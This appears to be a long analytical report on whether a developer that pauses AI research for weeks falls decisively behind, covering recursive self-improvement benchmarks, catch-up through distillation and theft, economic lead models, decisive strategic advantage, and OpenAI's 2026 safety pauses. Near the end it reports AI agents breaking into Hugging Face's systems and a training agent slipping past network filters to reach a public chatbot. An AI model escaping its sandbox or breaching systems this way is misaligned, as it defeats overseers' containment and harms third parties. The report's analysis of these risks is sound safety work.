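*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) measures whether AI agents can improve on research that already works. The authors' employer, Scale AI, collected 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data and designing models. Each agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or the equivalent. Its score is how much of the gap to a theoretically perfect solution it closes. On one task the starting solution solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed 71% of the gap.

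The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the part of the process that Ord expects to have one of the longer generation times. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or took shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, has not arrived.

A perfect solution may be impossible, so 29.7% doesn't mean that agents are 30% as good as human researchers. The tasks are also small and well defined, so they leave out the largest experiments and the choice of what to study. But scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 24.9%.

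METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace comes closest to measuring the speed-up factor. Its central figure is twice the historical rate, but METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Four weeks at Anthropic would therefore contain about 5 to 12 weeks of progress at the historical rate. Davidson and Houlden also measure speed-ups against a past rate, that of 2020 to 2024. If the pace has doubled since then, their forecast of three years of progress in one year amounts to only a year and a half of progress at today's rate.

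A higher pace doesn't show that the feedback loop could sustain itself without more chips or staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, sets its threshold at the point where the loop could do so. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet crossed that threshold and that a software intelligence explosion would require crossing it.

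## Can a developer that falls behind catch up?

After a four-week stop, a developer can shorten its rival's clock lead only if it researches faster than the rival did at the same software level, for instance with more chips, or gets part of its progress from other people's work (spillovers). In Daniel Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars, spillovers are the wind that pushes both.

In the four-week example, at today's pace of research, copying has to close about 6% of the capability gap a month to keep it from widening. At ten times that pace, it has to close about 60% a month. Nobody has measured how fast copying closes gaps, but the lags between existing developers allow a rough estimate.

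### Publication, hiring and imitation

The easiest way for a developer to catch up is to use what others publish. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the developers of nearly all leading language models have built on it since. Developers can also publish a whole model by releasing its weights, or trained parameters, but Epoch AI notes that the leading American models remain closed, while nearly all the leading Chinese ones are open. Open models help a developer that is far behind a great deal, but one only four weeks behind the leader would mostly find them weaker than its own.

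Researchers who leave one developer to join or start another bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, for example. But recruiting an experienced researcher can easily take more than four weeks. Recruits may also have less to bring once AI does most of the research, because they may no longer follow the details. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the expertise needed to identify and fix problems as they become less involved in AI research.

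A follower can also learn just from knowing that something works. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview showed how much a model could gain by reasoning at length before it answered. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, though R1 did not fully catch up. These two cases don't prove that imitation is getting faster, because matching GPT-4 took a very large training run, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had.

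### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

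This method favors the follower because it treats an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI also says the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

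To measure the gap between the United States and China, Epoch AI used a different rule, counting two models as equal if their scores were within one point. It found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. The longest lag, 14 months, came before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

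| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | From 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber only (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

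Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities are lagging. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was far behind in tests of cyberattack skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks based on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

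All these figures are calendar lags, so they don't show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, the same as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If GLM-5.2's developer takes longer than 3.4 months to reach 60, it is falling further behind, even though the lag looked short.

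Followers can match older models with far fewer resources than the leader used to build them. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about one-eleventh of the training computation, though the figure for GPT-5's computation is speculative. Epoch AI also found that DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release. This helps followers that have few chips, although the final training run is only part of the cost, as it was for DeepSeek's V3.

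### Distillation

To distill a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks and records the answers. The developer needs only access to the model, not the rival's weights or training methods, so it can start on the day the model goes on sale.

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" since late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory lists the models each company targeted and the ways it disguised its requests. According to Caixin (2026), the agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also allege that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on data it obtained through distillation, which would make its claim to have needed very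 little computing power false. China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

The agencies and other American critics differ over how much of China's progress distillation explains. The advisory calls it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. It also says distillation has narrowed the performance gap and cut research and computing costs, ExecutiveGov reports. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it only "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, in a comment quoted by Just Security. In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

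None of these statements includes an estimate of how much Chinese progress would disappear without distillation. The tests of Kimi K3 are only weak evidence. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, it still ended up far behind the American models at hacking. But the public versions of those models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so Moonshot may have had few such answers to copy. The testers switched those safeguards off for their comparison. Better evidence would be how much a company's progress slowed after it lost access to its rivals' models.

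A developer that has paused for only a few weeks also has less to gain from distillation than one that is far behind. Its own model can already do most of what its rival's released model can, and the rival may not have released its best model.

### Theft

In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. Stolen plans or code save a follower some research, but the follower still has to build and train a system. If it obtains stolen model weights instead, it can load them onto its own chips and run the leader's AI researchers that day.

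Stealing the leader's software could erase most of a large capability gap at once. In the four-week example, when the leader is progressing at ten times today's pace, its software supplies 3.1 times as much research labour as the follower's. If the follower stole an up-to-date copy of everything the leader used, the gap would disappear. If the copy were a week old, the leader would still be about 1.4 times ahead. Stealing only the model weights would help less, because the follower would also need the leader's methods for training the next system, although the stolen models could help it work them out.

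### Would copying keep up with faster research?

If a follower stays seven months behind the leader, the gap equals seven months of the leader's progress, so each month the follower must make progress equal to a seventh of the gap to avoid falling further behind. If half of that progress comes from copying and half from its own research, copying closes about 7% of the gap a month. If the lag is four months and all the follower's progress comes from copying, copying closes 25% a month.

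Both figures are above the 6% a month needed to keep the gap from widening at today's pace but well below the 60% needed at ten times that pace, so copying would have to become roughly two to eight times as fast. This estimate is rough because the lags reflect differences in training computation as well as in software, and nobody knows how much of the followers' progress comes from copying.

Distillation seems the least likely channel to speed up that much. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant AI systems internally first, and that outsiders might not notice even substantial automation. If a leader used each new system in its own research for three months before selling access, a distiller couldn't begin until then, and during an explosion the leader would already be far ahead. The leader might also decide never to sell its best research systems.

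Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Some users may get around controls like this, but the controls make copying slower and riskier at a time when a follower needs to copy faster.

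Some people doubt that withholding a model achieves much. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for several kinds of cyberattack. But a model can help attackers do serious harm even if it is well behind the best one, and the tests of Kimi K3 found that both were true of it.

Theft could speed up even if people still change jobs and pass on secrets at the usual rate. Kokotajlo expected spying to become harder because few people would know an automated laboratory's secrets, but a thief who copies a file of weights doesn't need to find anyone who understands it. AI can also do some of the hacking. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, a task that UK AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, the simulated network had no active defenders,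 and a leading laboratory would have better AI for defence than its attacker had for offence, so theft is a possible but unreliable way for a follower to catch up.

Copying therefore works best when the follower is months behind and the leader sells its models and progresses at today's pace. A developer a few weeks behind during an intelligence explosion would have much less to copy and would depend more on its own chips and researchers.

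### RAND's model of a widening lead

A follower that copies the leader's AI may still fall behind economically if the leader uses AI more widely and invests the proceeds. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models this contest between two economic blocs. The model tracks three gaps:

- the technology gap, T: how much more productive the leader's AI technology is
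- the deployment gap, D: how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy
- the hardware gap, H: how much more capacity the leader has to run AI

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader and the follower, so zero means they are equal and 0.69 means the leader is twice as far ahead on that measure. A temporary head start opens the gaps. Once it has ended, and as long as the leader has enough hardware, they change as follows:

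dT/dt = a·T + b·D

dD/dt = c·T − d·D

dH/dt = m·Y − e·H

Y is the income gap, which equals T + D if investment responds quickly. The coefficient a describes how the technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative if spillovers close the gap, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve faster than spillovers help the follower. The coefficient b is the rate at which the leader learns from using AI, and c is the rate at which better AI leads to wider use. The coefficients d and e are the rates at which the deployment and hardware gaps close by themselves, and m is how strongly extra income raises investment in hardware. (Sytsma uses λ and β for some of these coefficients, with different meanings from those in the growth equation.)

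If a is positive, the gaps keep growing. They can also grow if spillovers close the technology gap at a rate k, so that a = −k. With enough hardware, this happens when

b·c > k·d

so the two feedbacks between technology and use must together be stronger than the two forces that close the gaps. In one of Sytsma's examples, k and d are both 0.2 a year and b and c are both 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side only 0.04, so the leader pulls away although its technology spreads fairly quickly.

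A hardware shortage limits how much AI the leader can use, and therefore how much it learns. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. When investment responds quickly, the gaps grow if b·m > k·(e − m). A shortage that slows the leader at first can therefore make it harder for a poorer follower to catch up later.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. The table shows how often the gaps closed and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

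| Head start | Gaps close (fast / slow investment) | 100-fold income gap (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start made an extreme income gap more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. In the runs where neither happened, the leader was pulling away too slowly to reach a 100-fold gap in time. Of the runs that did reach it, 96% had a positive *a*. A shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to reach that gap as about ten years for runs with a positive *a*, the fastest taking three, and about 14.5 years for the rest.

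These percentages depend heavily on ranges that Sytsma largely had to assume, so they are not probabilities. The simulations draw values of *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws are positive and lead to a growing gap by construction. The ranges for *b* and *c* run from 0 to 1 because, as Sytsma acknowledges, there is no historical evidence to narrow them.

The upper limit for *a* also rests on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software progress doubles AI's effective computing power every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automating research makes this four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after spillovers, which gives 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. If half of the speed-up remained instead, the limit would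 be about 1.

The model may also underestimate how quickly followers catch up. Its strongest spillovers close 30% of the technology gap a year, or 2.5% a month, while the lags between AI developers suggest 7% to 25% a month. Sytsma based the range of spillover rates on studies of how quickly research loses its value, and technology may spread more slowly through whole economies than between laboratories. Sytsma also notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, a gap that grows without limit in the current model could level off at a very large size.

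### What a follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's AI progress and hardware construction. "Ecosystem containment" restricts the leader's access to other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how many of the 100-fold gaps each policy prevented within 20 years.

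| Policy | Technology gap feeds itself | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When the technology gap was self-reinforcing, even strong denial delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of only 1.3 years in the runs where it failed to prevent that gap. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial then prevented about a quarter of these outcomes. Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action.

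The poor results partly reflect how small the simulated policies are. Medium denial lowers *a* by 0.04 and strong denial lowers it by 0.06, but *a* can be as high as 0.5. Most positive values of *a* therefore stay positive, and the gap keeps growing. A policy that halved *a* would be a much stronger test of whether a follower can stop an explosion that has already begun.

### Does the model support the claim about weeks?

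Sytsma's shortest head start is a three-month period in which the leader receives an outside boost, which then fades. This is different from being three months ahead. At the middle of its range, the boost widens the technology gap by 0.5 a year, so three months of it put the leader about 13% ahead. That is close to the 15% gap that a four-week delay opens at today's pace. But the simulated leader usually gets a boost in deployment and hardware as well, whereas a four-week pause in research doesn't necessarily stop a developer from selling its existing models or receiving new chips.

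The technology gap in Sytsma's model also grows much more slowly than in the four-week example. With *a* at its maximum of 0.5 and no other feedback, the logarithm of the gap doubles in about 1.4 years. A 15% lead grows to about 30% in 15 months, compared with a threefold lead in the four-week example. The equivalent of *a* in that example starts at about 0.7 per year, before any spillovers, and rises tenfold as research accelerates, whereas *a* is constant in Sytsma's model.

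Even the value of 0.5 assumes that only the leader has automated its research. That may be reasonable for a follower years behind, but a developer four weeks behind would automate its own research about four weeks after the leader. Most of the advantage Sytsma calculates would then disappear.

The model also provides no threshold below which a delay is too short to matter. For a given set of coefficients, a smaller head start follows the same course as a larger one, only later. If a is 0.5 and there is no other feedback, cutting the initial gap to a third means it takes about 2.2 years longer to reach any given larger size. Even a one-day head start would eventually become a 100-fold advantage if neither the follower nor anything else changed the coefficients.

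## When would a capability gap be decisive?

In the four-week example, the leader ends up with about three times as much research labour as the follower. That gives it power over the follower only if the extra labour can achieve something important before the follower catches up or fights back.

"Decisive" also has several meanings. In the mildest, commercial sense, the company with the best system wins most of the market. Some companies keep that position after rivals match their product, for example by controlling technical standards that customers depend on. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent position in AI, because efficiency gains let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources.

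A state might instead gain superiority in one military domain, such as cyber operations, while remaining vulnerable in others. Or it might dominate economically. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. RAND's model of a widening economic lead also concerns lasting economic dominance.

Nick Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the most demanding of these ideas, because it requires the ability to take over the world. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a project could have this ability but be too cautious or ethical to use it, or could try and fail. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. An overwhelming advantage would let a state get its way with negligible losses,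 while a state with only a decisive advantage would almost certainly win but might still lose some of its cities.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats Dario Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" as equivalent to Bostrom's term. But the difference between the two matters when the weaker side has nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior. The United States still can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia considers vital.

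### Bostrom's analysis of lags

In 2014, Bostrom compared the usual lag between technological rivals with the time AI might take to go from human level to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country to develop each one was about 60 months behind with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, 49 with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, four with satellites and with intercontinental missiles, and one with human spaceflight.

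If the transition to superintelligence takes hours, days or weeks, a lead of a few months is enough for the first project to finish before the second begins. If it takes many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. For transitions of intermediate length, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

Bostrom illustrated the middle case with a project that takes a year to get from human level to superintelligence. For the first nine months, most of the improvement comes from people. The project then reaches a "crossover", after which the AI contributes most of its own improvement and becomes superintelligent in three more months. If a rival is six months behind, the leader becomes superintelligent three months before the rival reaches the crossover. He considered that lead enough for a decisive advantage.

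With a four-week lead, however, the follower is already two months past the crossover when the leader becomes superintelligent, and has only four weeks to go. The leader can finish before the follower reaches the crossover only if its lead is longer than the final stage, so a four-week lead would work only if that stage took less than four weeks.

The atomic bomb shows that even a lead of four years may not bring domination. Bostrom thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, between 1945 and 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected.

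People dispute whether the advantage was decisive. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while quickly building more bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recently recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to Germany.

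### The case that weeks could be enough

At the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate, the leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million researchers, who would do about 150,000 researcher-years of work in four weeks. Not all of that work would be useful, since many tasks have to happen in sequence, but the leader could put them to work on a single military problem.

Cyber operations are the most obvious way a short lead could become decisive, because they need no new factories. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists possible routes to a decisive advantage, including new weapons of mass destruction, the automation of key industries, and cyberattacks that completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. The leading side could also damage its rival's data centres or corrupt its AI training runs, which would extend a lead of weeks to months.

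Between identical developers, the capability gap grows only if r is above 1, and even then copying can shrink it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* therefore goes too far in claiming that once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage "can only grow" until it is decisive.

Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect fast and slow takeoffs disagree mainly about physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The first group thinks a software explosion would produce superhuman AI within months, which would then take only months, weeks or days to invent things that would have taken people centuries. A six-month lead in AI could then become a lead of centuries in weapons. The second group thinks AI has to automate the physical production of chips and other equipment before progress accelerates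 much. They still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years, but they think outsiders would see it happening.

Kokotajlo's benchmark for a decisive lead is 30 years during the Industrial Revolution. For a four-week lead to match that, technology as a whole, including physical technology, would have to advance about 390 times as fast as it did then. At 100 times the old pace, four weeks would be equal to less than eight years, and at ten times, about nine months. A software speed-up of ten or even thirty times is therefore far too small to make a four-week lead decisive by this benchmark, unless software alone is enough to win.

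The requirements also depend on who the leader is. In the 2014 discussion, Paul Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold increase in productivity. He thought a firm that became economically dominant was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anyone, unless its capabilities jumped rapidly and unexpectedly. But Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing power and infrastructure, and a thousand times that would far exceed all military spending. Kokotajlo also doubts that a company would fight a government directly. He imagines it taking control of the government from within, through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism.

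### Factories, submarines and slightly older AI

Chan and colleagues warn that even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, setting up supplies of specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, a leader with better designs still has to manufacture them, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

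The same paper questions whether any single step in capability would be decisive. AI at level 30 might give its owner complete superiority over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. A follower four weeks behind would probably have AI good enough to find many of the same software flaws and repair its own systems. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in largely digital domains, because both would move at the speed of AI. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. A small lead is therefore more dangerous where attacks need little physical work and defences need a lot.

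Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to domination. To overcome them, a leader would have to destroy the other side's weapons before it could launch them, disable the communications that carry the launch order, or intercept the missiles. Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani think AI could help with all of these but doubt that it could make success nearly certain.

Submarines are especially hard to find. The ocean is vast and noisy, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to pick out faint signals, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noises as decoys. A single surviving submarine might carry up to 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time.

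AI is better suited to finding missile launchers on land, since the United States probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. But a defender has cheap countermeasures, such as dummy launchers and netting over roads. An attack on command networks may be more plausible than either, though Delaney notes that a state can physically isolate them from the internet.

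The leader also could not test such an attack in advance. Someone would have to persuade a president to risk the country by trusting that an AI system had located every weapon. Armed forces usually take much longer to test a technology and change their procedures than researchers take to invent it. A four-week lead could easily disappear before a cautious military was ready to use it.

Winter-Levy does see a danger if AI improves faster than states can adapt. Better analysis of existing intelligence would be particularly hard to notice, because it would require no new sensors or missile defences that a rival could see. The rival might leave its launchers exposed for a few weeks because it didn't know anything had changed.

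### Acting before the gap opens

A follower that expects to lose its ability to resist has a reason to act early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links this fear to a tradition, going back to Thucydides, that sees uneven growth as a cause of war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed the argument as it applies to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to produce such an advantage. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

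Delaney breaks this argument into three claims, with China as the follower and the United States as the leader:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60%).
- The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

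Multiplying these gives about 25%. The probabilities are Delaney's personal judgements, but the second claim is useful for judging short leads. If a developer is four weeks ahead and sabotage stops it for six months, it ends up about five months behind. The follower could overtake it without doing better research, by damaging something the leader can't quickly repair. Possible methods range from cyberattacks and cutting cables to missile strikes, and Delaney considers the most violent ones the least likely.

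A small gap also gives the follower less reason to take such risks. Delaney stresses that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically make a country supreme, and that China might prefer to catch up by copying if it thought it could. The follower may also not know when to attack, because capabilities can rise gradually without crossing an obvious line. If progress were fast enough to make a four-week gap decisive, China might not recognise the danger in time.

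Fear of a decisive advantage can cause a war even if the fear is mistaken. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the dangers of a race, especially if a leader can't credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a ban on overthrowing foreign governments into the rules its AI systems follow, and have those systems block any attempt to build a successor without the ban. But the United States might be unwilling to bind itself so tightly, and China would still have to believe the commitment.

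### If software reaches a plateau

Suppose two developers have equal chips and their software eventually reaches the same ceiling. The follower reaches it four weeks after the leader, and from then on their software is equally good. If a particular ability is decisive, such as breaking into a rival's command network, the leader alone has it for exactly four weeks.

If a decisive advantage requires several times the follower's AI labour, the window can be longer or shorter depending on the multiple required. In the accelerating version of the four-week example, suppose progress stops abruptly when the leader's software reaches 370 times today's level. The leader has more than twice the follower's research labour for about seven weeks, starting before its progress stops, but more than three times as much for only about three days. If a decisive advantage required ten times as much, the leader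 would never have one.

For the gap to be decisive, the leader has to use its window to do something with lasting effects. If it delayed the follower's research by six months, its clock lead would grow from four weeks to about 30, leaving much more time for a second attack or for building weapons. If the attempt failed, a nearly equal rival would have a reason to retaliate.

The end of the window might not restore safety either. If each side could eventually destroy the other's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, each would fear that the other would strike first, even if their software were equal.

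### If progress continues

Without a plateau, the follower still gains each ability four weeks after the leader, but by then the leader has newer ones. Whether this makes the follower helpless depends on how well older AI can defend against newer AI. If r is 1, a follower that can defend itself at first may be able to do so indefinitely. If r stays above 1, the capability gap will eventually cross any fixed threshold for a decisive advantage unless copying, sabotage or a shortage of chips prevents this.

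For whole economies, too, a four-week head start matters very little at today's rate of growth but a great deal if AI and robots make output double in weeks, which Davidson thinks is plausible at the limits of technology.

| Time for output to double | Extra output from a four-week head start |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 4 weeks | 100% |

Even a head start of 100% would not by itself let a country outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson points out that if the other countries trade with each other, they grow as one large economy, so the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%.

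Davidson mainly doubts whether the leader could keep its technology to itself. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might earn the most by teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, but those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would then be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

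### Turning a brief lead into something lasting

A leader can keep an advantage after rivals catch up in software if it has by then acquired things they can't copy. Chips are the most direct example. If two developers have equally good software, the one with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI workers.

A leader can't acquire chips faster than factories make them. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows by about 10% in four weeks. At the end of 2025, that would have been roughly 1.5 million H100 equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI then had. A leader that obtained all of them would gain a large and lasting advantage. However, other companies have already ordered most of the chips due in any given month, so the leader would have to outbid them, or a government would have to seize the chips.

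Land and raw materials may be easier to secure quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a country or company at the frontier could make a temporary advantage permanent by buying rare earth minerals or good sites for power stations before others understood their value. A four-week lead in AI could be enough time to work out what to buy and to sign the contracts. But the contracts would hold only as long as governments enforced them, and a state that felt cheated could take the property back.

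Space offers far more resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the solar system. If it couldn't, space would only let an already dominant country stay dominant. A developer four weeks ahead in software would still have to build and launch the equipment, which would give a follower with nearly the same AI time to build its own.

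## What did the pauses of 2026 cost the companies that took them?

OpenAI twice stopped part of its research for safety reasons in the second half of 2026, then cancelled a model release planned for October. The stops lasted two weeks and up to 11 days, together close to the four weeks in the worked example. In November OpenAI still had one of the world's two highest-ranked models. This is some evidence that a developer can survive short pauses at today's pace, but neither stop covered all of OpenAI's research, and AI was doing only part of the work.

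### The summer pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

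The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted on August 28 and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued under stricter controls.

OpenAI's next model, Astra, caused a separate delay. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, many of the paused jobs had not resumed. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first, so capabilities research probably lost more time.

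OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first only to selected organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

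### The September pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

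This pause was broader than the summer one because it covered evaluation and tool use as well as training. It did not cover weaker models, or the use of the strongest ones without tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Most of the work stopped after the first run did, so it was paused for at most 11 days.

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training without any internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The change may put the company at a lasting disadvantage if models don't learn to search as well from a stored copy of the web as from the live one.

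### The model OpenAI didn't release

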